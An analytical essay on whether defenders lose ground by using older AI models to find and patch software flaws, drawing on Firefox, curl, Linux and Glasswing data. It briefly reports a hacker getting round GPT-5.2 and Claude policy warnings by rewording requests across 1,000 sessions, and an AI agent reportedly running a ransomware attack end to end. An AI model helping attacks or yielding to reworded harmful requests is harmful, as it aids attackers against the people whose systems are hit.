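Much of the evidence that basic security is enough comes from past attacks, most of which did not need a strong model. Axios cites Verizon figures showing that at least one in five incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those attacks exploited a flaw in a system, so a model better at finding flaws would not have helped against the other three-quarters.

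Past attacks, however, show what attackers found easiest at the time. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it believes is the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. The agent rewrote its own exploit in 31 seconds during the attack. Aspen Digital now describes exploiting flaws as the most common way into a network.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that slow adoption does not hold attackers back. They expect real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids, and note that early internet worms and teenage hackers briefly upset the balance between attack and defence. They still prefer investing in resilience to restricting models, since open-weight models are only months behind. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong,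 agrees with some of their policy conclusions but denies that AI's gradual effects so far show it to be like earlier technologies. It argues that defence must not slow down while attackers speed up.

The case for basic security still mostly holds despite this objection. A firewall that keeps an industrial controller off the internet also protects it from a stronger attacker, unless they find another way in. Uren already assumes that everyone will have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, which is why he calls for tighter security. He has little faith in safeguards built into models. In more than 1,000 sessions, the hacker he describes triggered one policy warning from GPT-5.2 and nine from Claude Opus 4.5, and got around them by rewording his requests.

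The case for the system over the model is easier to challenge, because it depends on defenders finding the same flaws as attackers. Semgrep's *Mythos* points out that if models find different flaws, an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. AISLE's success suggests that models do find different flaws. Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* reports that in August AISLE found six confirmed flaws, all of low severity, in curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. Days earlier, the Mythos model had reported that it could find no more. This is good evidence that a strong system can beat a stronger model, but attackers can build systems too, and theirs may find flaws that AISLE's missed.

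## Three questions that decide whether an older model costs a defender anything

The arguments for using the newest models and for using older ones can both be right because they apply to different tasks. Which argument applies to a task depends on whether attackers can make it harder, whether it matters if the attacker or the defender finishes first, and which step is the bottleneck.

### Can the opponent make the task harder?

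A *fixed-standard task* is one whose difficulty does not change when attackers get better models. One example is cleaning up old code, such as replacing outdated functions or adding missing input checks. Whether the new code passes the project's tests does not depend on which model attackers have. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, think defenders underrate this work, because one analysis can yield many repairs and the code's owners already have the tests and the authority to release the repairs. Once an older model does such a task reliably, a newer one can only do it faster or more cheaply.

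An *opponent-set task* gets harder when the attacker's model improves. Phishing detection is a clear example, and Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, show why with a simple model. Attackers send *N* emails to an organisation and want at least one person to click before anyone raises the alarm. If each recipient clicks with probability *c* and each email sets off an alert with probability *r*, the attackers' chance of success is

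(1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*) × (1 − *r*)^*N*

If 3 per cent of people click, the attackers do best by sending 26 emails, which gives them a 28 per cent chance of success. If AI writes emails as persuasive as those tailored to one victim, 30 per cent click, and nine emails give the attackers an 84 per cent chance. (The formula gives 77 per cent with the alert rates that Lohn and Jackson print, and 84 per cent if staff report one AI-written email in 200 instead of three in 200.) The defender's filter is as good as before, but it now has to catch one email in four instead of one in a hundred to bring the attackers' chance back to 28 per cent.

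Some tasks that tolerate an older model can come to need a frontier one. Choosing which published flaws to patch first has not needed an advanced model, because defenders could start with the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 CISA added about 240 flaws to that list, while about 4,000 new flaws were rated critical. According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, the list is short mainly because attackers lack the time to exploit the rest. If AI gives them that time, defenders will have to judge which of thousands of flaws matter on their own systems.

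### What happens when both sides improve

Theorists of conflict call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence-defence balance*. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, found that scholars lean towards thinking offence has the advantage in cyberspace but have no consensus. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides put in more effort, and treats better search tools as a form of extra effort.

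In their model, a system contains *N* unknown flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random, and defenders repair whatever they find. Attackers are left with

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, attackers keep 9. If each finds 50, they keep 25, but if each finds 90, they are back to 9. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

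The same formula shows how much an older model hurts a defender. Suppose the defender's model finds half as many flaws as the attackers' model. If attackers find 10 flaws, they keep 9.5, compared with 9 if the defender had an equal model, so the lag hardly matters. If they find 90, they keep 49.5 instead of 9. The lag therefore matters much more when both sides search thoroughly.

If Mozilla is right that a program's flaws are finite, finding them could stop being a task whose difficulty the opponent sets. The LessWrong essay guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code Mythos Preview reviewed, and that no later model will therefore find as many old ones.

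Lohn and Jackson give a reason for doubt. The rate at which a searcher finds new flaws falls over time roughly as 1/*t*^*k*. If *k* is above 1, the total number of flaws found is finite, and a faster search finds them sooner. Fuzzers have a *k* of about 3, but groups of human researchers have a *k* of about 0.4, so their total keeps growing as long as they search. A model that is only a faster fuzzer would help defenders, but one that searches as inventively as people might keep finding flaws for years, faster than anyone can repair them. New code also adds flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out.

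In other fields, defenders may never be able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding missiles on both sides will keep favouring the attacker, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would interfere with each other. There is also no finite set of persuasive emails to defend against, so phishing detection will probably remain opponent-set.

### Does it matter who is first?

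Garfinkel and Dafoe leave out the advantage of moving first, which some earlier theorists counted as part of the offense-defense balance. It needs separate treatment because a defender can have an excellent model and still be too late. A *race* is a task whose outcome depends on who acts first. Installing a patch is a race because a published patch shows attackers the flaw, which puts everyone who has not installed it in more danger than before. A race depends on the defender's lag behind the attackers, which may be much shorter or longer than its lag behind the frontier.

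The best evidence Garfinkel and Dafoe had in 2019, though not conclusive, suggested that attackers seldom rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so defenders had time to repair it. AI is changing that. The Linux kernel's guidance on *Security bugs* now recommends treating any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. The maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, writing as greg k-h (2026), confirmed in April that separate groups were reporting the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. But the kernel is among the most closely studied software in the world, whereas a hospital's custom program may have no one else searching it for flaws.

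When attackers and defenders find the same flaws, each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker holds. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that this overlap favours the defender. But it also makes a lag more harmful. Suppose both sides find flaws in the same order and attackers find 10. A defender with an equally good model leaves them none, while one whose model finds half as many leaves them 5. With random searches, the same lag left attackers only half a flaw more.

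### What is the limiting step?

The *limiting step* is the slowest part of a process, which limits the result however good the other parts are. In patching, it is usually installation. Lohn and Jackson calculated that if AI wrote both patches and exploits instantly, 30 per cent more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without either technology, because administrators would still be slow to test and install the patches.

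The limiting step also depends on the organisation. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance between offence and defence can be assessed only for particular operations between particular adversaries, since it depends on how well each side manages complex technology. Skilled labour dominates the costs of both attack and defence. Two defenders with the same model can therefore get very different results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools partly because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality.

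Attackers have limiting steps too. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the US and Israeli operation that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Much of the knowledge it needed about the plant was not stored on any computer, so the attackers had to rely on costly traditional espionage, and a better model would not have changed that. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by less than three months.

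In software repair, Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of generating candidate flaws from the costs of checking them, proving their impact, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it. A cheap model lowers the first cost but may raise the others. In one search of Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports would cost $5,600 to $56,000, compared with perhaps $5,000 to $20,000 for running the model.

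If a weaker model were right only 5 per cent of the time, finding the same 22 flaws would take 440 reports, and checking them would cost $22,000 to $220,000. Even if the weaker model were free, it would save at most $20,000 and add at least $16,000 in checking costs. A weak model can still save money if it only sorts code for a stronger model, or if the harness checks its output cheaply. For open-source projects, Pesoli and colleagues would therefore measure success by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

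### An invented example: 60 repairs a month

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software team can repair 60 flaws a month. Its older model finds 100 real flaws a month, and a newer one would find 1,000. With either model, one in ten of the flaws found is dangerous.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 100 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous flaws found | 10 | 100 |
| Flaws repaired | 60 | 60 |
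| Dangerous flaws repaired if the team picks at random | 6 | 6 |
| Dangerous flaws repaired if the team ranks them perfectly | 10 | 60 |

If the team picks flaws at random, the newer model doesn't help, and the team has ten times as many reports to read. It helps only if the model or someone on the team can also tell which flaws are dangerous.

An unrepaired flaw does no harm until someone finds it. Now suppose attackers get the newer model and find the same 1,000 flaws. After a month, a team that picks at random has left them 94 dangerous flaws, whichever model it uses. A team with perfect ranking has left them 90 if it uses the older model and 40 if it uses the newer one. The team with the newer model could repair its remaining 40 in the next 20 days, but the team with the older model does not know that its 90 exist. In this case, using the older model leaves the defender much worse off,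 provided its ranking is good. Repair capacity also matters more, since a team with the newer model and perfect ranking could repair all 100 dangerous flaws in the first month if it could make 100 repairs.

The limiting step can also change. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue waiting for repair while attackers gather around each one. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if defenders both find flaws and clear the queue faster than attackers' interest grows. In one example, also with invented rates, interest grows at 0.15, defenders find flaws at 0.25 and they clear the queue at 0.20. Repair is the limiting step, and each flaw is attacked 34 times on average.

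AI then doubles the speed at which attackers gather and at which defenders find and repair flaws. The queue now clears at a rate of 1.20, because the number of new flaws has not changed. Finding is now the limiting step. Defenders find flaws at a rate of only 0.50 while attackers' interest grows at 0.55, so the average number of attacks has no upper limit. This result depends on attackers' interest growing exponentially and disappears in a second version of the model where interest fades. Even so, a defender that is right to ignore better flaw-finding models today may need one after AI speeds up its repairs.

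### Predictions for the four fields

The table applies the three questions to the main tasks in each field. Its entries are predictions, and the biology predictions have the least theoretical support because Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

| Task | Can the opponent make it harder? | Is it a race? | Likely limiting step | Predicted cost of an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
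| Finding software flaws | Yes, until defenders have found nearly all of them | Increasingly | Repair | Large if ranking and repair are good, otherwise small |
| Installing patches | No | Yes | Testing and installation | Small |
| Detecting intrusions | Yes | Yes | Staff to investigate alerts | Large against skilled attackers |
| Detecting outbreaks | Rarely | Yes, against the spread of disease | Samples and laboratory tests | Small |
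| Screening DNA orders | Yes, if buyers try to evade it | No, an order can wait | Suppliers that do not screen | Large against skilled buyers |
| Detecting disinformation | Yes | Partly, because posts spread fast | Decisions about what to remove | Large for detection, smaller for the final result |
| Supporting commanders | Not when sorting documents, yes when planning against an enemy | In combat | Quality of intelligence and human approval | Small for sorting, uncertain for planning |

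Evidence could overturn these predictions in either direction. If newer models detected outbreaks days earlier from the same hospital records, older models would not yet have reached the standard for that task, though the standard might still be fixed. If a detector built on a 2024 model still caught most propaganda written with 2026 models, the attackers' progress would matter less than assumed in the table.

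## Finding software flaws

Using an older model to look for software flaws puts a defender at a disadvantage only if a better model can find flaws that the older one cannot. Mozilla has searched the same browser with successive generations of models, and three security companies have tested whether cheaper or older models can match Mythos Preview.

### Firefox from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Cyber

Mozilla's early attempts to find flaws in Firefox with AI used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a defender two years behind the frontier would have today. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its engineers had these models read high-risk code without running it. The results were somewhat promising, but the models raised too many false positives for Mozilla to use them on a large scale.

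Anthropic turned to Firefox in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of old Firefox flaws. Because some of these might have been in its training data, the researchers then had it search the current version for unreported flaws. It reported its first after twenty minutes, and by the time the researchers had checked and submitted that one, it had found fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. In two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 files and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

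Mozilla then built its own harness and used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox, the closed compartment where a browser runs web pages' code. The Firefox security team's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (Attack & Defense, 2026) reports that Mozilla's own experts found dozens more vulnerabilities after the work with Anthropic.

When Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it put the new model into the same harness. Firefox 150 fixed the 271 flaws that the model found: 180 of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. That is more than the 258 security flaws that Mozilla fixed from all sources in 2025, according to monthly figures that Willison transcribed from Mozilla's chart. The monthly total ranged from 17 to 31 in 2025 and was 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

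Published advisories are a poor guide to this trend. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*) because Mozilla used to group flaws it had found itself. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each one (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), so the number of entries would rise even if the number of flaws did not.

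Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws in Firefox, and later findings confirmed this. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved defenders. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), the model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity and had shown that 30 known ones were more serious than people thought. Some of the 81 may be in code written since April, but Mozilla had missed the rest despite searching Firefox all summer with frontier models as good as Mythos Preview.

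### How much of the rise is due to the model

Mozilla attributes its results to much more capable models and a much better harness of its own. Both changed between 2024 and early 2026, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. The new harness lets the model write and run a test case and drop any suspected flaw it cannot reproduce, which directly addresses the false positives of 2024. Mozilla does not report running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the new harness. That model might have done better there, but writing and running tests is a long task, and models of its generation were poor at long tasks.

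The April figures are better evidence about the model, since Mozilla used several models in the same harness that month. Besides the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 41 that outsiders had reported and 111 that it had found itself. Mythos Preview found about a third of the 111, which Mozilla fixed in other releases. Other models in the same harness found another third, and other techniques such as fuzzing found the rest. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 flaws, roughly eight times as many as the other models, which found about 37.

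The ratio probably overstates the gap between the models, because each flaw counts only for the model that found it first and Mozilla had good reason to give most of its computing to the newer model. The flaws were also similar in severity. Mozilla rated 66 per cent of those Mythos Preview found as high severity, compared with 64 per cent of the 22 that Opus 4.6 found.

Ho examined the records of 21 large organisations, whose counts of high-severity and critical flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits had also raised spending on searches for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same spending. Ho thinks the new model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it produces fewer false positives and is better at judging which flaws matter. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer,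 supports the first point, saying in TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify* that there are "almost no false positives" among the flaws that come out of Mozilla's process.

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel comes closest to a controlled comparison. In the same research harness, GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in use in August, did so for 166. These counts include only flaws that the model could both find and exploit, and exploitation is the skill in which recent models have improved most. The gap in finding flaws alone is probably smaller than this nearly sixfold difference, although OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities.

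The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. That leaves about 630 that may have been new.

### Giving a small model the right function

In one AISLE test, Fort isolated the function containing the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, then asked eight models to each assess it in a single call, without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

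A model that calls all code flawed would also have passed that test. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort tested the models on both the flawed and repaired versions. Six models assessed each version three times, and a seventh assessed them fewer times.

| Model | Right on the flawed code | Right on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
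| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The six models raised false alarms in 12 of their 18 assessments of the repaired code, so the perfect scores on the flawed code are weak evidence that the models could tell flawed code from sound code.

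The second flaw in Fort's test was in the OpenBSD operating system and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Recognizing it requires several steps of mathematical reasoning. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully. Kimi K2 explained part of it, while Qwen3 32B, which had handled the FreeBSD flaw well, classified the code as secure.

In a third exercise, which included models that are now two years old, Fort gave more than 25 models a few lines of code that look unsafe but are not, because the program discards the user's input before it can do harm. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were wrong on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, now one year behind, was right with some hesitation, and Opus 4.6 was clearly right. But DeepSeek R1, which is older than either Opus model, was right four times out of four, and the cheapest version of GPT-5.4 was wrong. Newer models did not always do better, and one short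 exercise is weak evidence about a generation of models.

### Searching a whole file

In practice, nobody tells the defender which function to check. Semgrep tested how much this matters with the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, asked them to find the vulnerability, and ran each test eight times. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading closed models at the time, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. A model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of the flaw in only 3 of the 80 runs.

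The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then explained at least part of both flaws in every run, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested a setup between these extremes, where most defenders work. The researchers ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding harness. The model divided a file into sections, then a separate copy of it examined each section and could also look at other files. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

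Semgrep and Vidoc tested two of the same models on two of the same flaws, so comparing their results can show the effect of dividing the file. Semgrep's figures in the table count runs in which the model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of the flaw. Vidoc used a stricter standard that required the model to identify the root cause.

| Model and flaw | Whole file (Semgrep) | File divided by the model (Vidoc) | Function alone (Semgrep) |
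|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 8 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 went from never putting either flaw first to finding both every time, with no change to the model. The harness did not do the same for GPT-5.4, which never found the root cause of the OpenBSD flaw in Vidoc's test. Dividing the work well can therefore make up for a weaker model on some flaws but not on the subtlest.

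Vidoc's other three cases show the same limit. Both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, on every attempt, but neither fully reproduced the flaws in the video software FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In one wolfSSL run, the model found where a check was missing but named the wrong check. A maintainer who followed its advice would probably have left the flaw unfixed.

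Unlike a defender, Vidoc Security knew which files to scan. Scanning one file cost less than $30. At that price, scanning the 6,000 or so Firefox files that Anthropic covered would cost up to $180,000, and scanning the 35,000 files of the FreeBSD core would cost up to about $1 million, close to what OpenAI spent on Linux. A harness that costs $30 a file would be too expensive for most volunteer projects unless a cheaper method first picked out the files worth reading.

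Neither Semgrep nor Vidoc tested a model from late 2024, and all their models except DeepSeek R1 date from 2026, so their tests provide little evidence about defenders using models a year or two old.

### Missing access checks

Flaws in access control differ from other flaws because no single line of code is wrong, so the searcher has to notice that a check is missing. For example, an application may hand over a customer's record without checking whether the person asking is allowed to see it. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), published in August, tests models on four real applications in which people had confirmed 144 such flaws. *Recall* is the share of those flaws that a model finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are right.

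| Model | Flaws found, of 144 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 55 | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | about 42 | 29.4% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | about 35 | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about 23 | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Mythos | 20 | 13.9% | 80.0% |

Out of 17 models and settings, Mythos came fifth on precision and fifteenth on recall. GLM-5.2 beat it on both measures at $4.29 a run, but by only about three flaws, and the comparison is not fair. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw, while the other models had a prompt written for the kind being tested. Semgrep also scored Mythos with an AI judge and the other models with fixed matching rules. Those rules could have understated the other models' results by missing correct reports that were worded or placed differently. Semgrep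 says the choice of rule changed its figures enough that it is running the tests again.

GLM-5.2's results show how unstable such scores are. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), from June, it scored 39 per cent on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision. In August it scored 26.8 per cent, a drop four times as large as the difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos that month.

The choice of harness had a larger effect than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, and in one of them it did worse than Mythos. In the June test, GPT-5.5 scored 20 per cent in OpenAI's coding tool and 61 per cent in Semgrep's harness, which lists the places where an application accepts requests and points the model at them. Semgrep has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the harness, but the size of the effect is consistent with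 Vidoc's results from dividing up the files.

Newer models did not reliably do better on these flaws. GLM-5.3 found fewer than GLM-5.2, and in June Opus 4.6 scored higher than its two successors. Defenders seem to lose little here by using a model a few months behind the frontier, though Semgrep did not test any model as old as Opus 4.5. Without a specialised harness, even the best model missed more than 60 per cent of the flaws.

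### curl, after other tools had searched it

The program curl was a hard test for a new model because people had already searched its code thoroughly. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on daniel.haxx.se in May that AISLE's system and two other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those were vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Mythos then scanned curl's 178,000 lines for him.

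The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with almost no false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that the model was not enough of an improvement to make a significant difference to code analysis.

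He added that he could speak only for one codebase, and that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. The comparison also involves a single scan, which someone else ran at a cost he did not know. A team that spent weeks building a harness around curl, as Mozilla did with Firefox, might have found more.

Ho reads the result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found all the flaws in curl that Mythos would have found. That may be true, but some flaws still remained, since AISLE found six in August.

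### What a defender with an older model misses

Late-2025 models can find many real flaws when the harness is good. AISLE started running its system in mid-2025 and had reported more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects by April 2026. For most of that time, no model newer than Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 was publicly available. Most of the AI-assisted fixes to curl also date from before newer models were available. The evidence for late-2024 models is much worse, because Mozilla tried one and gave up.

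The harness's ability to confirm a flaw without relying on the model's judgement matters as much as the model's age. If a suspected memory error is real, a test case will usually crash the program, and a standard tool will report the crash. Mozilla rates such flaws by the type of crash and generally does not build exploits, so it does not need exploit-building skill, where frontier models are furthest ahead. Mistakes in checking certificates or permissions often cause no crash, so the defender depends more on the model, or a person, understanding what the code is meant to do.

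The table gives the likely results for a defender with a good harness. The two-years-behind column rests on thin evidence.

| Kind of flaw | One year behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar mistake within one function | Finds most, if the harness selects the function | Notices some, among many false positives |
| Memory error that a test can confirm | Finds many, but fewer per dollar than a frontier model | Finds few, because it is poor at writing and running tests |
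| Flaw that depends on several distant parts of a program | Misses many | Misses nearly all |
| Missing or wrong check that causes no crash | Finds some, depending mostly on the harness | Finds few, and needs an expert to confirm each one |
| Flaw left after repeated searches by strong models | Misses most | Misses nearly all |

Mozilla's record matters most for the third row. Several of the flaws it published from its work with Mythos Preview involved unusual events in separate parts of the browser happening in a particular order, and two were 15 and 20 years old. Opus 4.6 found some flaws that needed this kind of complex reasoning, so the ability did not appear all at once. But in Vidoc's tests, GPT-5.4, a model released in 2026, still missed a subtle flaw on every attempt, even with a reasonable harness.

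How much an older model's lag matters also depends on how often others have searched the same code. Stenberg expects almost any modern model to find a huge number of problems in a project that has never used AI tools. For a hospital's custom booking system, a model from late 2025 could supply months of useful work. In Firefox or the Linux kernel, most of the flaws such a model can find are already gone, so further searching is useful for finding flaws that only newer models or better harnesses can reach.

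Defenders can reduce their dependence on the model by changing a program's design. After researchers reported several escapes from Firefox's sandbox that all used one weakness, Mozilla changed the browser to block that route instead of repairing each case. When its engineers later read the harness's logs, they saw that the models had tried many times to escape that way and that the new design had stopped them.

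## Fixing flaws before attackers use them

A flaw that a defender has found stays dangerous until a fix is running on every affected machine. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software, write and test a fix, release it and get users to install it. Newer models have made finding flaws much faster. How much a defender loses by using an older model for the later steps depends on which of those steps take the most time.

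### Waiting for maintainers

Project Glasswing has the fullest public record of repairs, because Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software and tracks what happens to the findings. By 22 May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as high-severity or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of them, confirming 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

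Anthropic had a backlog of 827 confirmed serious flaws it had yet to report, more than it had already reported. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also short of time, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down for that reason. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only cover flaws that already had a patch, so the true figure is probably longer.

Anthropic expected many more patches to follow because most of the reports were recent and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The table covers flaws of every severity and compares Anthropic's May figures, some of which greg k-h quoted on a security mailing list, with those on its dashboard, updated in November (Anthropic, 2026).

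| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, about 60 per cent of the reports would still have had no patch. Some were duplicates or false positives that didn't need one, but the missing patches clearly weren't all for recent reports.

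In the 23 weeks between the two counts, the number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if no new ones arrived.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports a worse record, with only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the gap between VulnCheck's count and the dashboard's to different counting methods. VulnCheck counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard also counts fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report, so it is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

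But he accepts VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers. The outside firms reviewed only about 17 per cent of the findings. They confirmed 94.2 per cent of those, but that rate counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as correct. A later batch of Anthropic's reports to curl fared much worse. By VulnCheck's account, curl's maintainers had judged 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and rating the other six low severity. Since 26 October, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be made in public because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

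A small number of checked reports seems to work better. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Cornelißen's project checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80 per cent of them. Anthropic's equivalent figure is 12 per cent, although Cornelißen's sample is small and he chose the projects.

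An older model's extra false positives therefore need not add to maintainers' work, provided that whoever runs it confirms each flaw before reporting it.

### Companies that repair their own code

Companies that scan their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In May Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning code and proposing fixes, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. That is about 700 a week, thirty times the rate at which open-source maintainers have since patched flaws reported by Anthropic. Opus 4.7, a public model, was worse at finding difficult flaws than Mythos Preview, so a stronger model does not explain the faster repairs. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal process for disclosing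 flaws. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not give the severity of the 2,100 flaws or the number of companies.

Opus 4.7 dates from 2026, so its results are weak evidence of what defenders can do with models a year or more behind. The AI Cyber Challenge is better evidence. In this competition, run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, systems had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They took about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

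All the models in the final were older than Claude Opus 4.5, so a defender one year behind the frontier today has a better model than the finalists did. The August 2024 semifinal shows roughly what models that are now two years old could do: the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. The gain between the rounds is not all due to the models, because the code was different and the teams had a year to improve their harnesses, which also used older techniques such as fuzzing.

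The competition left out most of what delays a real repair. Its scoring checked that a patch removed the flaw without breaking the program's tests, but no maintainer had to find time to read the patch, decide whether it suited the project and release it. If a real patch also took a model 45 minutes, that would be about 0.2 per cent of the two weeks that Anthropic reports, so a model that wrote it in one minute would hardly shorten the total. A more reliable model could still help if reviewers found fewer mistakes in its patches, such as the wrong check that a model proposed for wolfSSL in one of Vidoc's tests.

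### Between the fix and the user

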